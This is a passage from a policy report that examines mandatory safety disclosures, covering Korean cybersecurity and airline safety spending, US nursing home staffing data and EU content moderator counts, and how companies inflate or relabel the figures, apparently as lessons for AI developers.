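KT's figures also show that the ratio of security staff to IT staff can improve because a company has fewer IT staff, not just because it has more security staff. KT's dedicated security staff grew by 9 percent in 2025, but their share of all IT staff rose by nearly a quarter, from 4.7 to 5.8 percent. KT's total IT staff must therefore have shrunk by roughly a tenth, which accounts for more than half of the improvement in the ratio.

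Spending comparisons also depend on companies' legal structure. SK Telecom runs its fixed-line and television business through a separate company, SK Broadband, while KT runs similar services itself. The reporters Ahn and Park Soo-hyung both used official filings, but Ahn counted SK Telecom alone and named KT as the carrier with the highest security spending. Park reported 143.4 billion won for SK Telecom, more than KT spent, but that figure appears to include SK Broadband. On that basis, SK Telecom's spending grew by 54 percent, not 70.

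Companies in different industries are even harder to compare. In 2024, security made up 3.5 percent of IT spending at Naver and 4.5 percent at Kakao, well below the average of 6.2 percent, and CEO Score criticised large companies for neglecting security. But an internet company's product is an IT system, so it needs many computers and programmers that a shipbuilder or a supermarket chain does not. It could protect its systems just as well and still devote a smaller share of its IT spending to security.

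Journalists use the filings, and many of these comparisons appeared within days of the June deadline. Their judgments can be hard to reconcile. Park Du-ho criticised Lotte Card, which had a large leak of customer data in 2025, for devoting only 9.8 percent of its IT spending to security that year, although none of the three mobile carriers reported a share that high. A bank or card company may well need to spend more than a carrier, but nobody has established what share would be enough for either.

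### Whether harm fell

Reported cyber incidents in South Korea rose 26 percent, from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *Roadmap for reporting, fixing and disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2026). The rise is weak evidence against the disclosure policy, though its supporters would hope for a fall.

The national count includes many organisations that never had to disclose anything. Private companies made 66 percent of the 307 reports of personal-data breaches in 2024, and 60 percent of those companies were small or medium-sized, according to 비즈한국's *Foreign Firms and SMEs Prone to Data Breaches Remain in the Dark*. Several companies that lost customers' data in early 2025, including the Korean arms of Dior and Tiffany, did not appear on the disclosure website. Dior's Korean company had sales of 945 billion won but was not listed on the Korean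 stock market.

Better security can also raise the number of reported incidents, since a company has to notice an intrusion before it can report it. DigitalToday reported that 7.5 percent of the 5,500 companies in a government survey did not know whether they had suffered a breach. If disclosure leads companies to hire more people to watch their networks, known incidents could rise even as actual intrusions fall.

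The breaches at SK Telecom, KT and Coupang do not prove that disclosure failed, either. The law deliberately covers companies with many customers, which are also the companies that criminals most want to attack. Attacks may also have become more frequent or more skilful over the same years. Without knowing how many breaches these companies would have had without disclosure, nobody can say whether it prevented some, prevented none or had an effect too small to notice.

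Companies with sales just above 300 billion won had to disclose from 2022, while otherwise similar companies just below that threshold did not. Researchers could estimate the requirement's effect by comparing how security spending and breaches changed in the two groups after that date. They would need private data on the companies that did not publish, and large breaches are rare enough that even a good study might be inconclusive.

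Research on the system has mostly dealt with its legal framework or individual cases, according to *Effectiveness of the Information Security Disclosure System and Policy Improvement Directions* (Jeong, 2025). Jeong's study examines how companies change their disclosures after a security incident. This could help explain cases such as SK Telecom's, but it does not address whether disclosure prevents incidents.

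### The extension to all listed companies

The government responded to the 2025 breaches by expanding the system. In January 2026 the ministry proposed removing the sales threshold for listed companies, according to MLex's *South Korea moves to expand mandatory cybersecurity disclosures to all listed companies* (2026). The Cabinet approved the change on 20 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

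The duty will then apply to all 2,648 companies on the country's two main stock markets, except shell companies set up to buy other businesses. That goes well beyond the 2021 draft, which the Listed Companies Association opposed as excessive. The new rules also cover organisations that must hold a government security certificate, and they end the exemptions for banks, other financial companies and public institutions. Small companies have until 2029 to comply. Choi (2026) reported in *All listed companies must disclose information security from next year* that the ministry had scheduled briefings for newly covered companies in five cities, starting in Seoul on 4 December.

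The ministry's stated reasons were to close gaps in coverage, respect the public's right to know and persuade companies to see security as an investment. It also plans to check the reported items more strictly and divide them into finer categories, which should make relabelling easier to spot because a company would have to say what kind of security work an expense paid for.

Some newly covered companies are already preparing. Kwak (2026) reported in *Mid-sized game companies overhaul security as disclosure duty widens* that the game developer Pearl Abyss had created a security division reporting directly to its chief executive and hired more specialists. The company also plans to have its finance, IT and personnel departments work together to count its security spending and staff accurately. Pearl Abyss's response is some of the best evidence that a disclosure duty can change what a company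 does before anyone reads the figures, although it rests on the company's own account of its motives. Another developer, Webzen, has an 11-person security office and expects the new duty to change very little.

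## South Korean airlines' published safety investment

South Korea also requires its airlines and airport operators to publish what they spend on safety. Like the security-spending law, this requirement is meant to encourage investment without prescribing an amount. But airlines can count engines and whole aircraft as safety investment, so a few large purchases can change the published figure far more than hiring a new safety team would.

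### What counts as safety investment

Article 133-2 of the Aviation Safety Act, added in 2019, requires South Korean airlines to publish their safety investment. *Analyzing the Public Disclosure of Aviation Safety Investment System* (Nam, Lee and Song, 2024) reports that no other country has a comparable system. American airlines publish rough maintenance costs in their financial reports, but nothing more specific about safety.

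The transport ministry ran a pilot from 2020 to 2022, which began with two airlines and two airport operators. Seventeen airlines took part in the first full disclosure in 2023. Each company reports its spending for the past two years and its plans for the current year and the next. A committee of experts reviews the statements before publication, and the ministry can ask for records, inspect the company or request corrections. The figures then appear on the company's website and a government aviation portal.

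Airlines count maintenance and repairs, including mechanics' wages, as safety investment, along with engines, parts, training and safety-management systems. From the start, they could also count spare aircraft and replacements for old ones. Research and safety publicity qualify too. Airport operators count runway works, fire engines and snowploughs.

Regulations already require airlines to buy many of these things. Nam and colleagues distinguish this required investment from voluntary investment, but the published categories sort spending only by what the money bought. Readers therefore can't tell how much an airline spends beyond its legal obligations, which is the spending the policy is meant to increase.

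### Why the totals rose

The following figures, in trillions of won, come from Nam and colleagues and two reports in The Asia Business Daily, *Last Year's Aviation Safety Investment 5.8453 Trillion KRW* (2024) and *6 Trillion Won Invested in 'Aviation Safety' Last Year* (2025). The three categories cover only airlines, while the total also includes airports.

| Year | Maintenance | Engines and parts | Replacing old aircraft | Total | Change in total |
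|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.53 | 0.39 | 0.71 | about 3.0 | |
| 2022 | 2.10 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 4.23 | +39.6% |
| 2023 | 2.94 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 5.85 | +38.2% |
| 2024 | 3.61 | 1.57 | 0.53 | 6.18 | +5.7% |

The large increases in 2022 and 2023 coincided with the recovery of air travel after the pandemic. Aircraft that fly more need more inspections and parts, so maintenance spending rises with traffic even if an airline's standards stay the same. Airlines also bought spare engines in 2023 because they expected demand to grow. The ministry first published spending per flight with its 2024 results, so the earlier totals don't show how much of the growth was due to more flying.

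Maintenance made up 61 percent of airlines' safety investment in 2024. It includes repairs to faults that appear in operation, which cost 490 billion won that year, up from 410 billion in 2023. An airline whose aircraft break down more often will therefore report more safety investment, other things being equal.

Total spending can also rise while spending on small but important categories falls. In 2022 the main airlines' spending rose by 46 percent, and maintenance, engines and aircraft accounted for all of the increase. Spending on training and safety systems fell from 85 billion to 83 billion won and made up 2 percent of the total. Nam and colleagues suggest that training costs fell because staff had left during the pandemic, and they warn that low spending on training could harm safety.

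Aircraft purchases distort the spending totals in both directions. The total rose by only 5.7 percent in 2024 because spending on replacing aircraft more than 20 years old fell by 55 percent. Excluding that category, spending rose by about 21 percent. Buying new aircraft also does not always make the fleet younger. Airlines replaced 14 old aircraft in 2023, but the fleet's average age still rose from 12.0 to 12.2 years.

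The figure for 2025 is the hardest to interpret. Kim (2026), in *Last year's aviation safety investment reached 13.3 trillion won*, reported a rise of 115 percent, with 17.4 trillion won planned for 2026. Airlines almost certainly did not double their safety efforts in a year. Kim listed new aircraft first among companies' investments, and the ministry had said in August 2025 that it planned to count new aircraft generally, not only replacements for old ones. The 115 percent rise is relative to the 2024 total as originally published, so if the 2025 total uses the wider definition, as seems likely, the two years are not comparable.

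### Which airline spends the most

Korean Air and Asiana Airlines invested 3.22 trillion and 1.41 trillion won in safety in 2024, together three-quarters of the national total. This mostly reflects their size. Nam and colleagues found that low-cost airlines spent 41 percent of their sales on safety in 2022, compared with 15 percent for the two larger airlines. They attribute the difference partly to low-cost airlines' cheaper tickets and partly to younger companies having to buy equipment that older ones already owned.

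The ministry's 2024 results include two further measures:

| Airline | Billion won per aircraft | Billion won per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Korean Air | 19.8 | 173.9 |
| Asiana Airlines | 17.2 | 123.2 |
| Air Seoul | 11.8 | 50.3 |
| Air Premia | 11.6 | 249.9 |
| Jeju Air | about 8 | 29.0 |

The figure of about 8 billion won for Jeju Air is based on an assumed fleet of 40 aircraft, roughly the number the airline had at the end of 2024.

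Korean Air and Asiana still spend the most per aircraft. Air Seoul comes third, although its total spending in 2023 was only about an eighth of Jeju Air's. Air Premia spends almost the same per aircraft as Air Seoul but five times as much per flight. These figures imply that each Air Premia aircraft made about 460 flights in the year, compared with about 2,350 for each Air Seoul aircraft. Air Premia flies many long-haul routes, so its spending is spread over fewer flights.

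None of these rankings shows which airline is safest. Korean airlines had two serious incidents in 2024, both involving cabin pressure, according to South Korea's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2026). One was at Korean Air, which spent the most per aircraft, and the other was at Air Premia, which spent the most per flight. One incident at each airline is far too few to suggest that high spending makes an airline less safe, but these incidents also give passengers little reason to rely on the rankings.

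### Jeju Air before and after the crash

Jeju Air, a leading low-cost airline, was promoting its safety spending before the first full disclosure. In June 2022 it announced that it would nearly double its safety budget, from 116.9 billion won in 2021 to 227.4 billion, as Yoo Hyun-seok reported in *Jeju Air Strengthens Safety Management System*. It also aimed for fewer than 2.93 safety events per 10,000 flights, compared with a national target of 3.3.

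Jeju Air reported 493.5 billion won of safety investment for 2023, almost twice as much as any other low-cost airline. These were the latest annual results available in December 2024, so a passenger choosing a low-cost airline by total safety spending that month would have chosen Jeju Air.

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air plane crashed at Muan International Airport, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. In August 2025, the ministry reported that the airline's safety investment had fallen by 36.5 percent in 2024, to 313.5 billion won. Nearly all of that spending came before the crash, although the Asia Business Daily wrote in its headline that investment was down "after" the accident.

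The Asia Business Daily also reported Jeju Air's explanation that it had made some investments early, in 2023, and that its spending on preventive maintenance had still risen by 2.7 percent in 2024. This is plausible, since one year's aircraft or engine purchases can easily make the next year's total look low. However, the increase in preventive maintenance spending was small compared with the rise of about 23 percent across all airlines that year. Differences in how much each airline flew may explain part of the gap.

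According to the *National Aviation Safety Plan*, which the country's accident investigation board issued jointly with the transport ministry and the weather agency, the aircraft struck birds while abandoning a landing attempt. It then landed without its landing gear down, ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. The plan does not explain why the gear was not down.

The embankment supported a localizer, an antenna that guides landing aircraft towards the runway. The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2025 that localizers usually stand at ground level, but the one at Muan stood on a concrete structure, which made the damage worse. At the time, the ministry was considering whether to demolish or rebuild such structures.

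These findings don't show that lower spending caused the crash. The concrete structure was also part of the airport, so the airline's safety investment would not have paid to remove it. Korea Airports Corporation, which runs Muan, had reported that its own safety investment rose 20.7 percent in 2023, to 89.5 billion won. Readers could not have learned from that total that a dangerous structure stood beyond the end of one runway.

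Inspections and fines can reveal problems that spending figures don't show. Government inspections after the crash found that some airlines had applied maintenance procedures incorrectly or missed inspection intervals, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government and Airlines Resolve to Mobilize All Resources for Aviation Safety*. In May 2025 the ministry fined Korean Air, Jeju Air and T'way Air a total of more than 3.5 billion won for breaking aviation safety law, as Financial News reported in *Muan Airport Disaster Not Even Half a Year Ago* (2025). Korean Air broke the law despite spending more on safety than any other Korean airline.

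Accident figures can't show whether the disclosure rule has made flying safer. South Korean airlines had one or two accidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and in several of them turbulence injured passengers or crew. With so few accidents, a real improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck. Nam and colleagues note that some studies of safety spending in other industries found little or no relationship with safety performance. They recommend testing which kinds of aviation spending improve safety, but the ministry widened the definition of safety investment without publishing such a test alongside its results.

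### How the new rules change what airlines gain

The first change was to count all purchases of new aircraft. Under the old definition, an airline got credit for replacing a 21-year-old aircraft but not a 19-year-old one, so it had a reason to delay replacement. The wider category removes that incentive, and newer aircraft may well be safer. But it also lets an airline raise its reported safety investment just by expanding.

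Spending on aircraft can outweigh all other spending in the published totals. The 14 replacement aircraft bought in 2023 cost an average of 85 billion won each, more than the main airlines together spent on training in 2022. One aircraft at that price would have raised Jeju Air's 2024 total by 27 percent. Jeju Air added three new Boeing 737-8s in three months in 2025, bringing its fleet to 44, according to Financial News' *Jeju Air Purchases 6th B737-8 Aircraft* (2025). An airline choosing between more training and another aircraft could raise its published figure with either, but the aircraft would also bring in fares.

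The ministry treats rapid growth as a risk. *Larger Airlines to Undergo Fresh Safety Certification from Scratch* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports that, under a plan the ministry announced in April 2025, airlines must pass a new safety certification when their fleets exceed 20, 40 or 80 aircraft. So an airline that buys its forty-first aircraft would report more safety investment and also trigger a review of whether it can still operate safely.

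The ministry also planned to count the costs of more staff, including pilots, cabin crew and the people who manage flight operations. This gives airlines some credit for hiring enough crew, which matters for safety as much as many kinds of equipment do. But pilots' salaries are an ordinary cost of running an airline. When an airline first includes them, its reported safety investment will rise because the ministry has reclassified them, even if the airline hires nobody and changes nothing about how it flies.

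The figures matter commercially because the ministry has used them since at least July 2024 to help decide which airlines receive rights to fly certain international routes. The April 2025 plan raised the weight of safety and security in these decisions from 35 to 40 points out of 100. The highest- and lowest-scoring bidders are usually 3 or 4 points apart, so a small advantage can win a route.

The ministry's draft rule for allocating routes would give 2.5 points to the airline that rates best on disclosed safety investment over three years, and fewer to the others. Assessors would consider investment per 10,000 flights and how fast investment was growing. The per-flight measure favours airlines with long-haul routes, such as Air Premia, while the growth measure favours airlines that increase spending steadily over those that buy early, as Jeju Air says it did in 2023.

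New aircraft could also earn an airline's bid points under two other headings, customer convenience and industry competitiveness. Another 3 points would depend on the number of maintenance workers per aircraft and its growth. This would partly offset the incentive to expand, because an airline that bought aircraft without hiring more mechanics would score worse on this measure.

The draft gives much more weight to safety records than to spending. Fines for safety violations count for up to 10 points, and accidents and deaths the airline was responsible for count for another 10. The ministry could also refuse an airline new routes for a year after a fatal accident. These penalties should discourage airlines from neglecting safety to buy aircraft. But most airlines have no serious accident in a typical three-year period, so they will often tie on that measure, and smaller items such as disclosed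 investment could then determine who gets the route.

The government has been slower to strengthen its own oversight. In November 2026 it announced a dedicated organisation for airport safety (Edaily, *Transport ministry creates airport-safety organisation*, 2026). But the number of posts for government airline safety inspectors did not rise in the year after the crash, although the April 2025 plan had promised more inspectors (Edaily, *No new inspector posts in the year after the Jeju Air disaster*, 2026). Since 2022 the government had sent Korean airlines more than 2,200 orders and recommendations to correct safety problems, but it was hard to confirm whether the airlines had complied on time. Passengers would probably learn more about an airline's safety from a list of its overdue corrections than from the amount it spent on new aircraft.

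## Nurse staffing in American nursing homes

The American government has published nursing homes' staffing levels since the late 1990s, and researchers have studied the effects far more closely than those of either South Korean law. Staffing also affects the outcome more directly than security budgets or aircraft purchases do. Nurses and aides wash, feed and medicate residents, so a home with too few of them can't look after everyone properly. In 2018 the government switched from homes' own staffing figures to payroll records, which let researchers see how inaccurate the earlier figures had been.

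### Hours per resident and the star ratings

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, launched the Nursing Home Compare website in 1998. The site's first report cards covered health inspections and average staffing, according to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*.

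The usual measure of staffing is nursing hours per resident day. If nurses and aides work a combined 370 hours in a day at a home with 100 residents, the home provides 3.7 hours per resident day. The total includes hours worked by registered nurses (RNs), who have the most training; licensed practical nurses, who have less; and nurse aides, who do most of the daily care.

CMS added star ratings in December 2008. Abt Associates (2014), a research company that helped design the ratings, explains the method in *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System*. Each home gets one to five stars for inspections, for staffing and for quality measures such as how many residents have pressure sores. The staffing stars depend on RN hours and total nursing hours, adjusted for how much care the residents need. From 2012, a home needed about 0.7 RN hours and 4.4 total nursing hours per resident per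 day to earn five stars. The overall rating starts from the inspection result, and very good or very bad scores for staffing and quality can add or remove stars.

The star ratings changed which homes people went to. In the first six months, four-star homes gained 4.7 percent in admissions relative to three-star homes, and five-star homes gained 2.1 percent relative to four-star homes, according to a study covered in Skilled Nursing News' *Why Getting an Extra CMS Star Can Boost a SNF’s Census* (2018). This gave homes a commercial reason to care about their ratings. But the overall rating also includes inspections and quality measures, so the study doesn't show that families would have responded to staffing hours alone.

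### When homes reported their own staffing

Until 2018 the staffing star rating relied on a form that each home filled in around the time of its annual inspection. Reported staffing improved quickly. Abt Associates found that the share of homes with one staffing star fell from 22.9 percent in January 2009 to 11.9 percent in December 2013, while the share with four or five stars rose from 37.8 to 53.2 percent. Median reported RN hours rose by 29.3 percent over the five years, but aides' hours rose by only 3.3 percent and practical nurses' hours hardly changed. RN hours count towards the staffing rating both on their own and as part of the total, so homes had the most to gain from raising them.

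Abt Associates also calculated the ratings homes would have received in the eleven months before the star ratings existed, and generally found less improvement then. This suggests that the ratings had some effect, but the company could not tell whether homes had hired more nurses or only changed how they reported their staffing.

In *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) studied 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013 to find out whether they were exaggerating their self-reported staffing and quality scores. Homes with five stars overall made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, compared with $10.44 at three-star homes. Accurate self-reported scores should tend to agree with the independent inspections, but the correlation between the two in the same year was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The self-reported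 scores also did not predict the following year's inspection results.

The researchers then found that, among homes with the same inspection rating, those that had gained stars from their self-reported scores mostly received about as many patient complaints as those that had not. The extra stars apparently gave families little information about the quality of care.

To estimate how many homes had inflated their scores, Han and colleagues set aside 1,345 annual records they considered honest, because the home had few complaints and its rating had not risen after self-reporting. They used these to predict the highest plausible rating for each of the other 3,033 records. The actual rating exceeded the prediction in 184 records, or 6 percent, which they classed as likely inflation. A looser statistical test raised the figure to 12.5 percent. The later published version, *Winning at All Costs*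 (2018), reported a range of 6 to 8.5 percent, according to Chief Healthcare Executive.

These rates are estimates of cheating, not counts of proven cases. The model predicted ratings from features such as a home's size and ownership, so a home that had improved much more than similar homes could look like one that had lied. The model would also miss small exaggerations. And because the ratings combine staffing with quality measures, the estimate doesn't show how many homes gave false staffing figures.

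A home could also fill in the form accurately and still mislead families, by bringing in extra staff for the inspection. In Medical Xpress' *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), David Grabowski, a health policy researcher at Harvard, described this temporary increase. Inspectors must not announce their visits, but they come about once a year, so managers can often guess when.

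*Gaming of Quality Inspection* (Huang and Hirth, 2015), a very preliminary draft, measures how much nursing homes raise staffing on inspection days in Oklahoma, where homes also report each day's staffing to the state. It compares 2007 with 2010 to 2012, using about 240,000 observations. On average, staffing per resident was 6.3 percent higher on inspection days. The increase grew from 5.0 percent before the star ratings to 7.9 percent afterwards, so the ratings probably encouraged homes to raise staffing more for inspections.

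But staffing on ordinary days also rose, by 9.2 percent. Homes had much less reason to exaggerate on those days, so this is some of the better evidence that they actually provided more care after the ratings began. It is still weak evidence that the ratings caused the increase, because the study had no comparison group of homes without ratings and had not yet included many homes that filed their records on paper.

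### Payroll records

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires nursing homes to submit staffing data based on payroll and other auditable records. CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)* describes the collection system, which also covers agency and contract staff. CMS has collected the data since 2016 and used them in the star ratings since April 2018. Homes now have to report staffing for every day of the year, so a few extra shifts during inspection week make little difference to the published figure.

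Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) analysed a year of payroll data from 15,399 homes, nearly all of those in the country, in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*. According to the trade publication McKnight's, seven in ten had reported higher total staffing on the old form than their payroll records showed. McKnight's also cited a Kaiser Health News analysis that found lower staffing on the new payroll measure in seven in ten homes, with an average drop of 12 percent. If homes had only been making honest mistakes, about as many should have understated their staffing as overstated it.

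A 12 percent drop means the old figures were about 14 percent higher than the new ones. If homes across the country raised staffing for inspections as much as Oklahoma's did after the ratings began, that alone would account for a little over half of the gap. The rest could come from exaggeration, mistakes or differences in what the two systems counted, so the drop doesn't mean that seven in ten homes lied.

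The payroll data also revealed shortages that the averages had hidden. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White of Abt Associates, 2019) tracked about 15,650 homes. The average home provided 3.85 hours of nursing per resident day, including 0.66 hours from RNs. Total staffing was about 17 percent lower on weekends than on weekdays, and RN staffing was 38 percent lower. Grabowski said that three-quarters of homes almost never provided the RN staffing that CMS expected given their residents' needs (McKnight's, *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*).

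CMS soon began to use this detail. Federal rules already required an RN on duty for at least eight hours a day. In 2018 the agency announced that it would give only one star for staffing to any home that reported no RN time on seven or more days in a quarter. According to *Some nursing homes reported staffing levels in 2018 raise concerns*, a report by the health department's inspector general, 27 percent fewer homes reported days without an RN after the announcement, but 7 percent more reported days on which an RN worked less than the required eight hours. Some homes may have added just enough RN time to avoid reporting a day with none.

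The inspector general saw these changes as a sign that staffing was improving overall. They are the clearest evidence that homes responded to the payroll figures, although some homes may only have started recording RN hours more carefully. The homes were also responding to a penalty, which is a stronger incentive than publication alone. CMS did not use the payroll data to enforce the daily staffing rules themselves, according to the inspector general's full report.

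It is much harder to say whether the switch to payroll data increased average staffing. Many homes' published staffing fell in 2018 because CMS had changed the measure, a problem that LeadingAge New York, an association of care providers, also raised. Comparing the published figures from before and after the switch would therefore make staffing look worse even if every home had kept the same staff.

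Also, payroll records can prove that a company paid someone, but not that the person worked on safety. This limit matters more for AI developers than for nursing homes.

### Whether residents became healthier

Nursing homes' reported quality scores rose even faster than their staffing. Abt Associates found that the share of homes with five stars for quality measures grew from 10.1 percent in 2009 to 34.8 percent in 2013. But the homes supplied most of this information themselves, and CMS changed the set of measures in 2012.

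Inspection results are more independent. CMS fixes the share of homes that can receive each inspection rating, so those ratings can't show whether homes are improving overall. The underlying inspection reports recorded fewer or less serious problems over time, except at one-star homes, but Abt Associates could not separate the effect of the ratings from other changes in the industry.

Payroll records made the staffing figures more reliable, but not the health figures. Grabowski told McKnight's in 2019 that CMS rarely audited measures such as pressure sores and pain, which left them open to the same bias as the old staffing reports. If the published health scores improved after 2018, residents might have been healthier, or homes might have reported fewer of the residents' problems.

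More staff seem to improve residents' health. Illinois began paying homes up to $38.68 a day extra for each resident covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, depending on how well staffed the home was. Andrew Olenski and colleagues compared changes in residents' health under this policy with changes in a group it did not affect and found modest improvements, according to HealthDay's *Policy incentivizing high staffing of nursing homes may improve patient health* (2026). So if disclosure led homes to hire more nurses, residents would probably benefit somewhat. But Illinois got its improvement by paying for staff, which costs a government far more than publishing staffing figures.

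### New Jersey's hospitals

A 2005 New Jersey law requires disclosure in hospitals too. They must display the number of nurses and patients on each ward for every shift, and the state publishes quarterly averages online. De Cordova, Rogowski and colleagues (2019) studied the results in *Effects of Public Reporting Legislation of Nurse Staffing*, using reports from 2008 to 2015 from the state's 72 or 73 hospitals.

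The number of patients per RN fell in 10 of 13 specialties. On general medical and surgical wards it fell from 5.5 to 5.1, and on children's wards from 2.7 to 2.4. It did not change in adult intensive care, and it rose slightly in one type of psychiatric ward.

Rutgers, where de Cordova works, announced the study under a headline crediting the law with the improvement. The researchers wrote that they could not conclude the law was responsible, because they had no comparable figures from before it and hospitals across the country were hiring more nurses in the same period. Their paper gives an example of why the national trend matters. After Texas required hospitals to set up staffing committees, RN staffing there rose by 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent nationally.

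Patients also seem unlikely to have put much pressure on New Jersey's hospitals. De Cordova and colleagues found almost no publicity about the law when it passed, and a patient who reads the notice on a ward has already chosen the hospital. The researchers think managers may have compared their figures with competitors' or feared criticism, but they did not test this.

The law didn't specify which nurses to count, so supervisors used their own judgment. Some may have included nurses in charge of a shift or new nurses still in training, neither of whom had patients of their own. The correlation between each hospital's published figures and a separate national survey was only 0.21. The survey was an imperfect check because it included managers and teachers, but such a weak correlation makes the published figures a poor basis for choosing between hospitals. Both sources did show staffing improving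 across the state.

A second study covered 146 New Jersey nursing homes, which must also publish their staffing. Staffing ratios did not improve, according to the headline of HMP Global Learning Network's *Mandatory Public Reporting Does Not Improve Staffing Ratios In Nursing Home Sample*.

California has instead limited the number of patients per hospital nurse since 2004. In a 2006 survey that de Cordova and colleagues cite, 88 percent of California's medical and surgical nurses had cared for five or fewer patients on their last shift, compared with 19 percent in New Jersey. Nearly a decade later, after years of disclosure, New Jersey still averaged more than five patients per nurse. The two states may have differed before either law, but other studies also found that California's limits improved staffing. The evidence that the limits made patients safer is mixed.

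### Turnover

Two homes can provide the same nursing hours even though one keeps its aides for years and the other replaces most of them every year. Aides in the second home often won't know the residents they care for. Payroll records let CMS track how long people stay as well as how many hours they work, and the staffing star ratings now account for turnover, according to *Risk of Discharge to Lower-Quality Nursing Homes Among Hospitalized Older Adults*.

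Reporting turnover alongside staffing levels makes it harder for a company to look better staffed by hiring quickly. A headcount, like those that online platforms publish for their content moderators, stays the same if a company replaces everyone who leaves. At OpenAI, a turnover figure would have shown the departure of experienced safety researchers even if the company had filled every post. Turnover needs some interpretation, however, because dismissing careless staff also raises it.

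### Spending on nurses, and payments to owners

A study of more than 12,000 homes, summarised in Center for Health Care Strategies' *Understanding nursing home spending and staff levels*, found no clear relationship between what homes spent on nurses and how many hours of care they provided. The median home spent 23 percent of its revenue on nursing staff and provided 3.7 staffing hours per resident day.

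The share of revenue a nursing home spends on nursing staff can be a misleading guide to its staffing levels, partly because homes differ in revenue. *Nursing Home Staffing Expenditures and Levels are Impaired by High Medicaid Payer-Mix* compares homes by the share of their residents on Medicaid. Homes with the highest shares provided 3.40 nursing hours per resident day, against 4.08 at those with the lowest, but spent a larger proportion of their revenue on nursing staff because they had less revenue. A family that chose a home by its spending ratio could easily end up with fewer nurses. A safety ratio could mislead in the same way if a poorer AI developer spent a larger share of a much smaller budget.

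Owners can also inflate a home's spending. Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, studied payments by Illinois homes to related companies (those with the same owners). An owner might sell a home's building to another of their companies and have the home rent it back at a high price. The rent raises the home's costs and lowers its profit, but the owner still receives the money.

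To measure this, Gandhi and Olenski compared changes in reported costs at homes that began paying a related company with changes at homes that did not. Renting from a related company raised property costs by an average of $1,744 per bed a year, and paying one for management raised management costs by $1,124. They found little change in how the homes operated or cared for residents, so the extra money probably did not buy a better service. They estimated that 68 percent of the industry's profits in 2019 were hidden in this way. If the homes had spent all of these hidden profits on RNs, average RN time would have risen from 0.69 to 0.93 hours per resident day.

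The estimate comes from one state and assumes that homes' costs did not rise for other reasons just as they began using related companies. Gandhi and Olenski could make the estimate only because Illinois has required homes to report payments to related companies for more than two decades. A law on safety spending would need a similar rule, since an AI developer could buy computing from its own parent company at an inflated price.

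Trade groups have cited nursing homes' low reported profits to argue that the homes can't afford minimum staffing levels. A 2024 federal rule would have required a registered nurse on site at all times and at least 3.48 nursing hours per resident day. Two federal courts ruled against these requirements, and Congress barred CMS from enforcing them through September 2034. CMS then withdrew the requirements, effective February 2026, in *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025).

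## Content moderators under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union already makes large technology companies publish how many people they assign to one kind of safety work, content moderation. Moderators decide whether posts, videos and advertisements break the law or a platform's own rules, and remove or restrict those that do. Since late 2023, the biggest platforms have had to report how many moderators they have in each language. These platforms include YouTube and Facebook, whose owners also develop AI.

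### What platforms must publish

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 42(2), as given in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each of them to publicly report the human resources it dedicates to moderating its EU service, broken down by official EU language, and to describe moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) says the count should include contractors as well as employees. These platforms publish new reports at least every six months.

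A moderator who can't read Latvian will struggle to tell whether a Latvian post is a threat or a joke. Officials at the European Commission, which enforces the law on the largest platforms, saw the number of moderators in each language as a major issue, according to Communications Daily's *EC First Online Platform Transparency Reports Show DSA is Working* (2023).

The DSA sets no minimum number of moderators, but it requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create and to undergo a yearly independent audit (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). The Commission can therefore use a low moderator count as a reason to investigate.

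### What the counts showed

BusinessLive (2023) published several of the first counts, which came from a senior Commission official. The later figures below for YouTube, TikTok and Meta are sums of the figures in the language tables of *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a brief by INACH, a network of groups that campaign against online hate. X's later figure comes from its *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024.

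| Platform | First report, 2023 | Later report | Who the later figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 16,974 | 12,084 (second half of 2024) | 6,337 for EU languages, 5,747 for content that needs no particular language |
| TikTok | 6,125 | 4,357 (second half of 2024) | EU languages only |
| Meta | – | 7,752 (February 2025) | EU languages, including some work on posts from outside the EU |
| X | 2,294 | 1,275 (April–September 2024) | All moderators worldwide |

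X, YouTube and TikTok, the three platforms with two figures, all reported fewer moderators the second time, but only X's decline is clear. YouTube's first report had no separate category for moderators who work on images and other content that needs no particular language. By the second half of 2024, almost half of its moderators were in this category. Google had also warned that the sum of its language figures might not equal the number of individual moderators, because some speak several languages. TikTok's first total may have included people who moderate in Turkish or Arabic, or whose work needs no particular language. The later sum leaves them out, so TikTok's moderation team may not have shrunk.

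X changed its counting method too. In 2023 it listed people under every language they spoke professionally, so all 2,294 people appeared as English speakers. Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) reported that 81 of them also spoke German and 52 French. A year later, X listed each person once by primary language and put additional languages in a second table. Together the two tables show 140 people covering German and 141 covering French. Unless X applied a looser standard to additional languages, its German and French coverage grew while its whole team shrank by 44 percent.

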